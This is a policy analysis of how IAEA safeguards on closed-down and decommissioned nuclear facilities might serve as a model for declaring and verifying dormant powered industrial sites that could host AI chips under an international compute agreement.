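# Safeguards on closed-down nuclear facilities as a model for dormant powered sites that could host AI

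## Why an idle site might matter to an agreement on AI computing

Several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree to limit the computing power anyone may use to develop AI. Such limits would cover how many AI chips a state has, where they are and what they are running. An aluminium smelter that shut last year has none of these chips, so it breaks no limit. But it may still have a grid connection big enough for a large AI data center, and someone could later install the chips there. Should a state in such an agreement have to declare the smelter while it stands empty, and if so, when could it stop?

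Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, keeps verifying a facility after the operator has closed it and taken out the nuclear material. It stops only once the equipment essential to running the facility has been removed or disabled. It is not obvious that this practice carries over to a smelter, which is more ordinary than a reactor.

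### Safeguards and declarations

*Applying Nuclear Safeguards During Decommissioning*, by Wagman, describes IAEA safeguards as technical measures for verifying that countries honour their legal obligations not to misuse nuclear material and technology. The state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors visit to count, measure and seal the material and to review footage from their cameras. The obligations continue while an operator dismantles a facility. Wagman counts more than 200 nuclear facilities that had permanently stopped operating by March 2023.

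Two kinds of agreement give IAEA inspectors their rights. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on the IAEA template INFCIRC/153, puts all of a state's nuclear material under safeguards. An additional protocol, based on the later template INFCIRC/540, adds to it by giving the IAEA more information and access to more places. The protocol matters for empty sites because safeguards under the comprehensive agreement centre on nuclear material, whereas the protocol lets inspectors ask to visit places that have none, including those the IAEA already considers decommissioned.

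Both agreements rest on declarations, which are a state's formal statements of what it has and where. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported. It distinguishes checking that the declared things are as the state described them from checking that the state left nothing out. In the paper's AI example, a state declares the large computing clusters on its territory and the other parties verify that it has omitted none.

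A duty to declare facilities also makes failing to report one a breach in itself. Without that duty, inspectors who find an unreported facility still have to show that somebody was using it for something forbidden.

Under arms control treaties, states have declared equipment and production capacity as well as material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the 1922 naval treaty, under which the parties exchanged inventories of their capital ships. It also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states have declared 97 production facilities.

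### What an AI chip needs

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why accelerators are a practical target for regulation. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but computing hardware is physical, so inspectors can find and measure it. Few companies make it, and one of them, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

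The usual unit for measuring AI computing capacity is the H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia. According to Scher and colleagues, it performs 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work and draws 700 watts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), or 10 million watts, around the clock. That is about 1,000 watts per chip, because the servers, network and cooling also need power. One megawatt therefore supports about a thousand H100s. This rule is rough and goes out of date because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

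A 10 MW site filled with H100s, chips that were already old by 2026, could pass the training limit proposed in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues in a little over a day. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024. The site's ten thousand H100s would together perform about 10^19 operations a second at their rated 16-bit speed, so they would reach the limit in 10^5 seconds, or roughly 28 hours. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, but developers can make up the loss with a coarser number format that runs twice as fast, and the treaty's own table gives the same 1.2 days.

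Chips can be moved by truck, but a grid connection is fixed to its site, and developers have struggled to get one in recent years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* reports that many new AI data centers need 100 to 1,000 MW, as much as a medium-sized city, and that grid operators face lead times of more than two years for connections to clean energy supplies. ACEEE, an American research group on energy efficiency, calls "speed to power" data-center developers' most important operational challenge.

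The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the finances of data centers in different countries and finds that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. In the model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. Anthropic, an AI company with a stake in the forecast, expected in 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50,000 MW by 2028.

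That pressure makes old sites more attractive. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some utilities have restarted retired coal plants to serve data centers. The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* suggests putting AI clusters where coal plants are about to retire, because much of the energy infrastructure is already in place. Both cases concern lawful construction in a country with no limit on AI computing, so they are evidence of what developers want, not of how a state might cheat.

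### Sites with power and no accelerators

A *dormant powered site* is an idle industrial site that keeps a large electrical connection, or the equipment for one, and holds no AI accelerators. Three kinds come up most often:

- A cryptocurrency mining farm is a hall or a yard of containers whose machines do the calculations behind a currency such as Bitcoin, and it tends to go idle when the coins no longer pay for the electricity.
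- An aluminium smelter makes metal by driving a very large, steady electric current through dissolved ore, and when it shuts, the substation and the transmission lines may stay behind.
- A retired power plant has stopped generating, but it may keep the switchgear and the lines that once carried its output to the grid.

A useful fourth comparison is a former AI data center whose chips are gone. It is the closest counterpart to an emptied nuclear facility because, unlike the other three, it once did what the agreement would limit. The mining farm is also full of computers when operating, but its chips can normally do only the one calculation its currency requires.

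A site's *latent capacity* is the AI computing it could support if someone installed accelerators and any other missing equipment. By the rule above, an idle smelter with a usable 100 MW connection has a latent capacity of about 100,000 H100s. This figure is an upper limit, and it does not account for how long the work would take or whether the owner could get the chips.

The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this count, add that single sites reach 500 MW. Together the sites could power about ten million H100s, roughly half of the world's stock of frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million. The agency counted mining operations, so its total shows how much power one industry has connected, not how much of it is dormant.

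"Large" has no agreed meaning here. Ten megawatts is a convenient reference point, partly because Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably identify a working data center above that size. But 100 kilowatts will run 100 H100s in a single 12-metre container, and an ordinary mid-sized business may draw that much. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies to any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which would need only about 16 kilowatts at the same power per chip. That cut-off makes sense for chips but would be unworkable for electrical connections, because ordinary businesses could exceed it.

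### What states have agreed so far

As of late November 2026, no binding international agreement requires a state to declare AI computing in any form, whether chips, working data centers or empty halls with a substation. The question about dormant sites therefore concerns a possible agreement.

Reporting on compute is still an idea at the United Nations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system, which it says computer scientists are discussing, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing would check for the notice before granting access. Even if states adopted this system, the notices would cover training runs, not sites.

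In September 2026, the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In their statements, both governments mentioned exchanging views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

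President Trump then met President Xi in Shenzhen and announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has given details of what these would contain or when negotiations would begin. According to the US Treasury secretary, the two presidents also agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump has meanwhile said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A register of data centers seems unlikely to come out of this soon, though a year earlier there was no dialogue of this kind.

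Wider forums have moved no faster. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November by extending talks on autonomous weapons for two years without committing to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Four days later, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The United States and the European Union both objected to it.

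One national precedent closer to the subject was the American executive order on AI of October 2023, which required companies to report large data centers to the government (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

No one appears to have published a proposal to list dormant powered sites. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposed agreements and verification plans into categories, including registries of chip locations, satellite surveillance and power monitoring, but have no category for sites with power and no chips. Two works discuss related measures. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider making states declare every data center above about 5 MW, but prefer to track the chips, partly because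 most data centers have no AI chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers the reverse of a dormant site, a store of chips that are not supposed to be running, and suggests that inspectors check its layout to make sure it isn't being used as a data center.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues probably comes nearest to covering idle sites. They mention that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has secretly become a data center, but as a search for hidden chips, not as a standing list of sites. Article V would require each state to keep its larger groups of chips in declared facilities, register them within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. A broken or surplus chip still counts as working until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. Article V has no such rule for a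 building after its chips are removed.

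## How the IAEA treats a nuclear facility after it stops operating

Under nuclear safeguards, a state must keep declaring a reactor that has no fuel and letting inspectors in, typically once a year, until the IAEA concludes that the reactor can no longer work. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has no rule for an emptied building.

The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) divides a facility's life into six phases: planned, under construction, in operation, shut-down, closed-down, and decommissioned for safeguards purposes. The last three apply to a facility that has stopped operating, and they differ by whether nuclear material, usable equipment or neither remains on the site. The glossary has no legal status, so the treaty texts take precedence where the exact wording matters.

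### The right to keep visiting

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must account for its nuclear material and describe the facilities that use it. This *design information* covers a facility's purpose, capacity and location, the layout of its important equipment, and the route nuclear material takes through it. The state supplies it on a form called the design information questionnaire and must report relevant modifications in advance.

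Inspectors may then check the description against the building. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints both of the IAEA's templates. Under paragraph 48 of one of them, INFCIRC/153, the IAEA "may send inspectors to facilities to verify the design information provided to the Agency." The IAEA calls these visits *design information verification* and must give at least a week's notice.

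The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) describes how inspectors visit a facility to look for modifications that the state has not declared and to confirm whether the facility is operating. They walk through the building and compare it with the drawings. They may also measure rooms with a laser, read the instruments in the control room, take samples that could reveal traces of nuclear material, and photograph equipment. Sensitive photographs can stay at the facility under an IAEA seal.

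During routine inspections, inspectors check the nuclear material and the accounts, and they may go only to the "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state have agreed on. On a design visit they can also enter other areas, including rooms with no nuclear material. This makes design visits more useful than routine inspections in an emptied facility, where there is little or no material left to count.

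Paragraph 48 sets no end date for these visits. In its 2014 guide, the IAEA interprets its right to visit as lasting until it has confirmed that the facility is decommissioned for safeguards purposes. But the guide has no legal status either, and a state could object because paragraph 48 ties the visits to the purposes in paragraph 46, most of which concern measuring and tracking nuclear material that an emptied building no longer holds.

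The definition of a facility in paragraph 106 supports the IAEA's reading. One part covers any location that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, a unit that gives less weight to low-enriched uranium. A location might stop meeting that part if it gave up the material. The other part lists types of plant, including reactors, fuel fabrication plants and reprocessing plants, and sets no condition on what they contain, so a reactor without fuel still counts as a facility.

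The additional protocol removes most of the doubt for states that have one. Article 2.a.(iii) requires "a general description of each building on each site, including its use," along with a map. Article 18 defines a site as the area the state marked out in its design information for a facility, "including a closed-down facility." The state must update this declaration by 15 May each year or confirm that nothing has changed. An emptied plant therefore stays in the yearly declaration, along with the other buildings on its site.

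### Stopped, with nuclear material still inside

A *shut-down* facility is not operating but still contains nuclear material. According to the IAEA's glossary, it also "could be restarted in a short time." The term covers both a reactor stopped for repairs and one that has been idle for years. The state tells the IAEA as soon as it plans the shutdown, gives the expected duration, and reports again when it plans to restart. Routine inspections and design visits continue.

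Some of these facilities are *permanently shut-down*. The operator has permanently stopped using the facility for the purpose stated in the design information questionnaire, but some of the nuclear material is still there. Dismantling may already have begun. The IAEA's 2014 guide uses "extended shut-down" for much the same condition, while the 2022 glossary distinguishes the two terms, so the older documents need careful reading.

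The state's duties hardly change when a shutdown becomes permanent. The guide prescribes the same reports and visits, and warns only that access may be harder to arrange because most of the staff have left. An operator's promise never to restart does not reduce the requirements while the fuel is on site.

### Emptied, but perhaps still usable

In the next phase, the site becomes a *closed-down* facility, which Article 18 of the additional protocol defines as one where "operations have been stopped and the nuclear material removed" but which is not yet decommissioned. The glossary also requires that operations have stopped permanently and that the removed material include *retained waste*, which is material the operator has stored because it cannot currently be recovered.

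Inspectors can tell fairly easily when a reactor is empty, because its fuel comes in separate assemblies that they can count. This is harder at a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, because some of the material sticks to pipes and filters, and the operator may be able to recover part of it only by taking the equipment apart. Perhaps for this reason, the 2014 guide describes the material in a closed-down facility as removed "to the extent possible," whereas the treaty text has no such qualification.

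*Safeguards for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Facilities* (Stern and Moran, 2018) divides the closed-down phase into two states. In a *state of preservation*, the nuclear material has been removed from the facility, but the operator could bring it back into operation. In a *state of decommissioning*, the equipment is being removed. The IAEA had already used both names in its 2014 guide, where a facility enters the state of decommissioning once its country has told the IAEA that it has decided to decommission the facility.

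The distinction shows how close a facility is to being usable again, but it does not release the state from any of its obligations. Inspections and design visits continue during preservation. During decommissioning, inspectors also check which essential equipment has been removed or no longer works, make sure the design information is complete, and look for signs of undeclared activity. The IAEA removes its own monitoring equipment when it is no longer needed.

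According to the guide, a plant that was completed but never commissioned also belongs under preservation. No nuclear material has ever entered it, but until it qualifies as decommissioned, inspectors keep visiting to confirm that it is not operating. Such a plant fits the formal definition awkwardly, since its operations never started and so cannot have stopped. Still, its inclusion means that the IAEA will monitor a site solely because of what it could be used for. The AI counterpart would be a data center that a company finished but never filled with chips. A smelter is a weaker match because it was not built for AI.

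Facilities do not always go through the phases in order. Stern and Moran note that some operators start dismantling one area while another area still holds nuclear material. The glossary allows for this by classifying the whole facility as permanently shut-down until all the material has been removed, regardless of how much equipment is already gone.

### The essential equipment list

The IAEA uses an *essential equipment list* to decide when an empty building is no longer a nuclear facility. It draws up a separate list for each facility, naming the equipment, systems and structures that the facility needs to do its declared work, or that affect its capacity or the amount of nuclear material it can hold. The IAEA treats a facility as decommissioned only after everything on the list has been removed or made inoperable.

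The IAEA's guide gives six criteria for choosing the items:

- whether the item is essential to the main process, which means all the steps needed to make the facility's product;
- whether it is commercially available and easy to acquire;
- whether it is complex to modify, reinstall or repair;
- whether inspectors could easily detect that somebody had done so;
- whether it is highly significant for safeguards;
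- whether its makers specially designed or prepared it to process, use or produce nuclear material.

For the last of these, the guide refers to the list in Annex II of the additional protocol and the "trigger list" of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their controls on nuclear exports.

The guide does not rank the criteria or explain how to weigh them against each other, and they can conflict. A turbine meets the first criterion because a power station cannot generate electricity without one. But turbines are ordinary commercial goods, and one would be little help to a state that wanted plutonium for a weapon. The structure that holds the fuel inside a reactor is also essential, and it is specialised and difficult to replace, openly or in secret. Inspectors presumably care much more about that structure than about the turbine. The criteria are harder to apply to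 a hall with a substation but no chips, which a later section discusses.

Some items belong on the list even though they contribute only indirectly to the main process. The guide mentions the machines that move fuel, the racks for fresh fuel, the pond where spent fuel cools and the containers that carry fuel between sites. Without these, an operator would struggle to move nuclear material in or out.

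Article 18 of the protocol calls a facility decommissioned when "residual structures and equipment essential for its use have been removed or rendered inoperable." Essential items can therefore be disabled instead of removed. The building can stay, as can anything inside it that is not on the list of essential equipment.

The rest of that definition is less strict about storage than about other uses. The facility must be one that "can no longer be used to handle, process or utilize nuclear material," but it may still be capable of storing the material as long as it "is not used to store" it. The drafters may have accepted that almost any room can hold a container, so no owner could prove a building incapable of storage. The protocol requires incapacity only for uses that depend on specialised equipment.

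The IAEA prepares the list while the facility is under construction, when inspectors can still see parts that concrete will later hide. The state has to tell the IAEA before changing anything on the list, so when the operator wants to close the plant, the state and the IAEA already know what will have to be removed. An agreement that started with sites that had long been idle would not have this advantage.

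### Who decides that a facility is finished

The operator dismantles the plant and the state declares it decommissioned, but the IAEA decides whether it has reached that status. Under the IAEA's glossary, a facility enters this final phase "when the IAEA has determined" that operations have permanently stopped, the nuclear material has been removed, and the essential equipment has been removed or no longer works. *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle*, by researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Y-12 National Security Complex in the United States, explains that a state's legal obligations under a comprehensive safeguards agreement continue until the IAEA makes this determination, whatever the operator believes.

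The paper also raises the question of whether a facility's status should depend partly on facts about the state as well as the plant. Two identical reactors might then leave the safeguards system on different terms because one is in a country with more of the other technology needed for a weapon. This would let the IAEA focus its effort where it matters most, but states would find the terms harder to predict and could more easily call them unfair.

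Some of the practical guidance is recent. *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities*, a Sandia National Laboratories report for fiscal year 2022, notes that the IAEA had listed guidelines for facilities under decommissioning among its research needs. The Oak Ridge and Y-12 researchers say the IAEA has issued high-level guidance to states on every phase after operation.

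National nuclear regulators also use the word "decommissioned," but with another meaning. They are concerned with the radiation that remains. The IAEA safety guide *Decommissioning of Medical Industrial and Research Facilities* describes decommissioning as the "administrative and technical actions" that allow a regulator to lift some or all of its controls. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile* (2025), a plan for another safety guide, likewise describes the aim as removing sites "from regulatory control."

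The two findings can come years apart. A contaminated hall whose machinery has all been cut up could satisfy safeguards inspectors long before anyone could safely use it for something else. The reverse also seems possible. A safety regulator might have no interest in a plant that never held nuclear material, since there is nothing to clean up, while safeguards inspectors still visit because the equipment would work.

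### A power reactor from last operation to last visit

Suppose a state with both kinds of agreement decides to close a power reactor for good. It tells the IAEA as soon as it has made the plan. When the reactor stops, it becomes permanently shut-down, with fuel still in the core and more fuel cooling in the pond. Inspectors keep checking that fuel. INFCIRC/153 allows an average of up to one sixth of a "man-year" of routine inspection per reactor each year. It defines a man-year as 300 days of one inspector's time, so the limit is an average of 50 inspector-days per reactor.

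The operator then opens the core, moves its fuel to the pond, and eventually sends all the spent fuel to another facility for storage or disposal. According to Wagman, the IAEA typically installs extra cameras or monitors for this transfer campaign and regularly reviews what they record. Inspectors may also examine large casks that leave the site as "empty" to confirm that they are. The IAEA monitors the transfer so that it never loses track of the fuel, which remains under safeguards at its destination.

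A reactor is closed-down once all its nuclear material has been removed. If the operator leaves the equipment in place, the reactor is in a state of preservation, which can last for years. The treaty limit on routine inspections drops to one a year, which paragraph 79 sets for any facility with no more than five effective kilograms of material (equivalent to about three tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%). Design visits do not count towards this limit and are now the main safeguard against a secret restart.

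Next the state informs the IAEA that dismantling will begin. The operator removes the essential equipment piece by piece, and the state sends updated design information as the work goes on. In Wagman's account, the reactor core comes out last because it is the most important item. The fuel was removed long before, so "core" here means the structure that held it. That structure goes to a waste treatment facility.

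The state's final update to the design information is its formal notice that the reactor is decommissioned. Inspectors confirm that there is no nuclear material and that every item of essential equipment has been removed or cannot work. The IAEA then determines that the reactor is decommissioned and ends both routine inspections and design visits. The owner may still face years of demolition and cleaning under the national regulator, but that work is no longer a safeguards matter.

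The operator physically destroys the means of restarting the reactor between preservation and the final finding. No step in the sequence depends on how long the reactor has been idle. Several reactors have returned to service after their owners retired them, as the next section describes.

### Visits after the finding

In states with an additional protocol, inspectors can still return after a facility is decommissioned. Article 5.a.(iii) gives them access to "any decommissioned facility," and Article 4 limits the purpose to confirming the state's declaration that it is decommissioned. The IAEA calls this *complementary access* and must give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. Inspectors may look around, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors.

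These visits have no fixed schedule. Under Article 4, the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what a state has declared, and it may visit a decommissioned facility only to the extent necessary to confirm its status. The definition of a site in Article 18 mentions closed-down facilities but not decommissioned ones. Unless it shares a site with another facility, a decommissioned building therefore apparently drops out of the state's yearly declaration, though the IAEA can still visit it.

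According to the IAEA's guide, this right extends to facilities that were decommissioned before the state's comprehensive agreement came into force. Inspectors may therefore visit a former nuclear facility that was never under safeguards while it operated.

A state that wanted to revive a decommissioned facility would have to declare it again. The IAEA expects preliminary design information when a state decides to build a facility, and INFCIRC/153 requires that information as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. A state that rebuilt a decommissioned reactor without telling the IAEA would be in breach before it loaded any fuel.

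The power to return depends on the protocol, which not every state has accepted. The NPT Briefing Book lists 144 states with one in force at the end of 2025, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which choose which of its measures to accept. Another 12, including Iran, had signed one but not brought it into force. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA would have to seek a special inspection to return to a decommissioned facility, which involves consulting the state and obtaining its agreement to the extra access.

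### Uranium mines and ordinary industry

The discussion so far covers current and former nuclear facilities, but an aluminium smelter has never been one. Its nearest nuclear comparison may be a uranium mine, which supplies an essential input to the facilities that inspectors worry about most.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement alone does not cover mines. Paragraph 33 of INFCIRC/153 provides that safeguards "shall not apply thereunder to material in mining or ore processing activities." The additional protocol adds limited reporting requirements. Article 2.a.(v) requires the state to report "the location, operational status and the estimated annual production capacity of uranium mines," and the same details for plants that concentrate uranium and thorium ore. The state must also report current production for the country as a whole, and for a single mine or plant if the IAEA asks.

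The words "operational status" suggest that idle mines belong in the declaration, since asking for every mine's status would make little sense if only working ones counted. But the protocol does not define the phrase or specify how long a mine must be out of use before it leaves the list. There is no essential equipment list for mines and no finding that one is decommissioned.

In return, the burden is small. Under Article 2.a.(v), the state does not have to account for the material in detail, and an annual update is enough. Inspectors can visit a declared mine at 24 hours' notice, look around, take samples and examine records of where the material went, but they do so selectively. The state also reports each mine's production capacity separately from the current output of the country's mines. An agreement on AI could use this format for dormant sites, listing each site's location, status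 and the size of its electrical connection.

The comparison is weaker for deciding which sites to list. A state can identify its uranium mines without much argument because they produce uranium, but a large electrical connection can serve a smelter, a steelworks, a cold store or a data center, and nothing about the connection itself indicates AI. Enriching uranium also takes electricity, yet neither template requires a state to declare factories or substations just because they have a large supply of it.

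The additional protocol covers some other places without nuclear material, but each has a specific nuclear connection. States declare, for example, research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture of rotor tubes for uranium enrichment centrifuges. The AI counterpart of these places is closer to a chip factory than to a smelter.

For ordinary industrial sites, the IAEA relies on its power to ask questions when it has a reason to. If it thinks activities outside a nuclear site might be functionally related to that site, it can request a description of them, and the state must make "every reasonable effort" to provide one. Article 5.c goes further and lets the IAEA name any location for environmental sampling. If the state cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring location or by other means. Inspectors can therefore visit a disused smelter that was never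 on a list, but only if something has first drawn the IAEA's attention to it.

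## What experience with closed nuclear facilities shows

Facilities that no longer run have become a regular part of the IAEA's work. Wagman counts more than 200 permanent closures, and according to the Sandia report *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities*, nearly a quarter of the nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards were not operating in 2022. These figures measure slightly different things. A reactor waiting for repairs is not operating but has not closed permanently, and Wagman's count may include plants that the IAEA has already released from safeguards.

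Neither source separates facilities that still hold nuclear material from empty ones, and a smelter resembles only the empty ones. A reactor with spent fuel in its pond needs regular inspection whatever happens to its equipment, so both figures overstate the effort that goes into watching empty buildings.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. These covered over 1,300 facilities and "locations outside facilities," which are places that use only small amounts of nuclear material. That averages a little over two per place, so an emptied reactor that inspectors visit once a year gets less attention than average. But those visits may continue for decades, and the IAEA expects its total workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

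A shortage of experienced staff is also a constraint. The Sandia project to train one early-career specialist in safeguards for facilities under decommissioning found separate courses on decommissioning and safeguards, but none on combining them. It also reported that few people have experience in both.

### Whether inspectors can do less at an emptied site

American national laboratories returned to this question at least five times between 2016 and 2022. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safeguards at Facilities that are Shutdown or Closed-Down*, a 2016 Brookhaven National Laboratory study, started from the premise that visits to closed plants take inspectors' time away from other sites. It reviewed existing approaches to see whether the IAEA could trim them. In 2018, Stern and Moran recommended ways to make the visits cheaper and more effective. The Y-12 National Security Complex produced recommendations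 in 2020 and a study of possible efficiencies in 2021. Its researchers also worked with Oak Ridge on the 2022 paper mentioned in the previous section.

The studies all start from the observation that safeguards effort falls in two steps, first when the nuclear material is removed and again as the essential equipment is removed. Between these steps, inspectors spend less time measuring uranium and plutonium and more time checking whether the building has changed and whether its equipment would still run. A dormant powered site would start at this middle stage because it has no chips to count.

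Potential savings are probably smallest at a plant that is empty but intact, because the visits that guard against a secret restart are already infrequent. Once the operator has removed the reactor core or cut up the process lines, inspectors can safely visit less often, because a restart would take far longer and involve conspicuous work.

*Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle*, the Oak Ridge and Y-12 paper, links safeguards effort at a closed plant to *acquisition path analysis*, the IAEA's assessment of the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each would take. The paper considers how that assessment should change when a facility moves from one phase to the next, and how much inspection work the IAEA could save once essential equipment is gone or disabled.

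The IAEA has since described its own method in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Its analysts sort the routes into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). The agency checks short routes, and those that involve more sensitive material, more often and more intensively. Analysts also use a declared facility's technical features to estimate how long a state would need to misuse it. An intact reactor without fuel would presumably count as a shorter route than one without a core.

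A state's circumstances already affect how often inspectors come, but not when a facility can leave the safeguards system. The IAEA says the revised method doesn't change states' rights and obligations, and that it differentiates between states "without discrimination" because it looks at their technical capabilities, their type of agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about them. This partly answers the worry about fairness that the Oak Ridge and Y-12 question raises, since two identical reactors leave the system on the same terms even if one gets more visits before then.

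By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied this method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. But these were the easy cases, because all 45 had an additional protocol and the IAEA had concluded that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. It had yet to adapt the method for states that did not meet both conditions.

An agreement on AI could copy this division. All parties would use the same definition of a dormant site and the same exit condition, but inspectors would visit a site more often if it had a short lead time and was in a country with many accelerators.

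### Reactors that came back

The small reactor at Yongbyon, which produced the plutonium for North Korea's first nuclear weapons, has restarted twice after long shutdowns under IAEA monitoring. The first shutdown began in 1994 under a deal with the United States and lasted eight years. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and restarted the reactor within about two months.

The second shutdown is the better test, because this time the parties tried to make a restart difficult. North Korea shut the reactor in July 2007 under an agreement with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia. From November, American specialists supervised its "disablement," steps that they expected would take about a year to undo. North Korea blew up the cooling tower in June 2008. Then the talks broke down, and in April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors again. It announced in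 April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and by late August satellite images showed signs that the reactor was running.

The IAEA did not treat Yongbyon as an ordinary closed-down facility. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the inspectors worked under a special monitoring arrangement it had negotiated with the IAEA for the shutdown. Their access depended on the political deal and ended with it. The reactor also still had fuel on site, so by the definitions in the previous section it would have been shut-down rather than closed-down.

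The choice of equipment to disable matters as much as the legal arrangement. North Korea never rebuilt the reactor's cooling tower and instead cooled the reactor with river water through a new pump house. The tower had seemed essential because a reactor needs cooling, and its televised collapse was convincing. The reactor's graphite core, which would have been far harder to replace, stayed in place throughout. A list of items to remove therefore has to allow for substitutes, and an item's size and visibility are poor guides to how long its loss will delay a restart.

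Full dismantling would have been more secure, but it needs the owner's help. 38 North's *A How-To Guide for Disabling and Dismantling Yongbyon* (2019) bases its workforce estimates on full cooperation from North Korea. It also warns that some hazards may be discovered only after work has started.

Entergy shut Palisades, a power reactor in Michigan, in May 2022, took the fuel out of the core and sold the plant to Holtec, which had planned to dismantle it. Holtec instead decided, openly and for commercial reasons, to reopen it. In August 2025, after a review of about two years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission restored the plant's authority to load fuel and operate. Equipment can decay even when nobody is dismantling it, and by then Holtec had found that many tubes in the steam generators needed repair.

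Palisades kept its spent fuel on site after the core was unloaded, so it was not an emptied facility. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it would have counted as permanently shut-down. "Permanently" would have described the owner's intention at the time, and the plant later changed owners.

The United States instead has a voluntary-offer agreement, as do the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states. Each offers civil facilities for safeguards, and the IAEA selects some of them. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, puts the number of selected facilities across all five countries at ten in 2024. Most American power reactors are therefore outside routine IAEA inspection, whether or not they are running. Palisades shows that an owner can reverse a reactor's retirement, but it provides no evidence of how well the IAEA's rules for closed-down facilities work.

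A Canadian example comes closer, because Canada has both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. The operators of the Bruce A station in Ontario took two of its reactors out of service in 1995 and 1997 and left them idle. Both were producing electricity again in 2012 after a long refurbishment. Safeguards had stayed in place, so nobody had to reapply them when the reactors restarted.

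Closed nuclear facilities usually follow the uneventful sequence described in the previous section, from the removal of the fuel to the last regular visit, but Wagman names no plant that has done so.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Bombing can also shut down a nuclear facility. Israel attacked several of Iran's facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the attacks hit seven that had held nuclear material and an unfinished research reactor at Khondab that held none, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran later said that a ninth facility, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, had also been attacked.

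A wrecked plant does not automatically leave the safeguards system. Its equipment may well be inoperable, but the IAEA cannot confirm the other conditions for decommissioned status without inspecting the site. Until then, the agency treats a bombed plant much like any other facility whose design has changed. In 2025 it asked Iran for updated design information on the damaged plants and a special report on its enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025).

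Inspectors' access in Iran has depended on politics. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming the work. By November, the IAEA had carried out inspections and design visits at many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November its Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee it, passed a resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, which stopped the inspections again.

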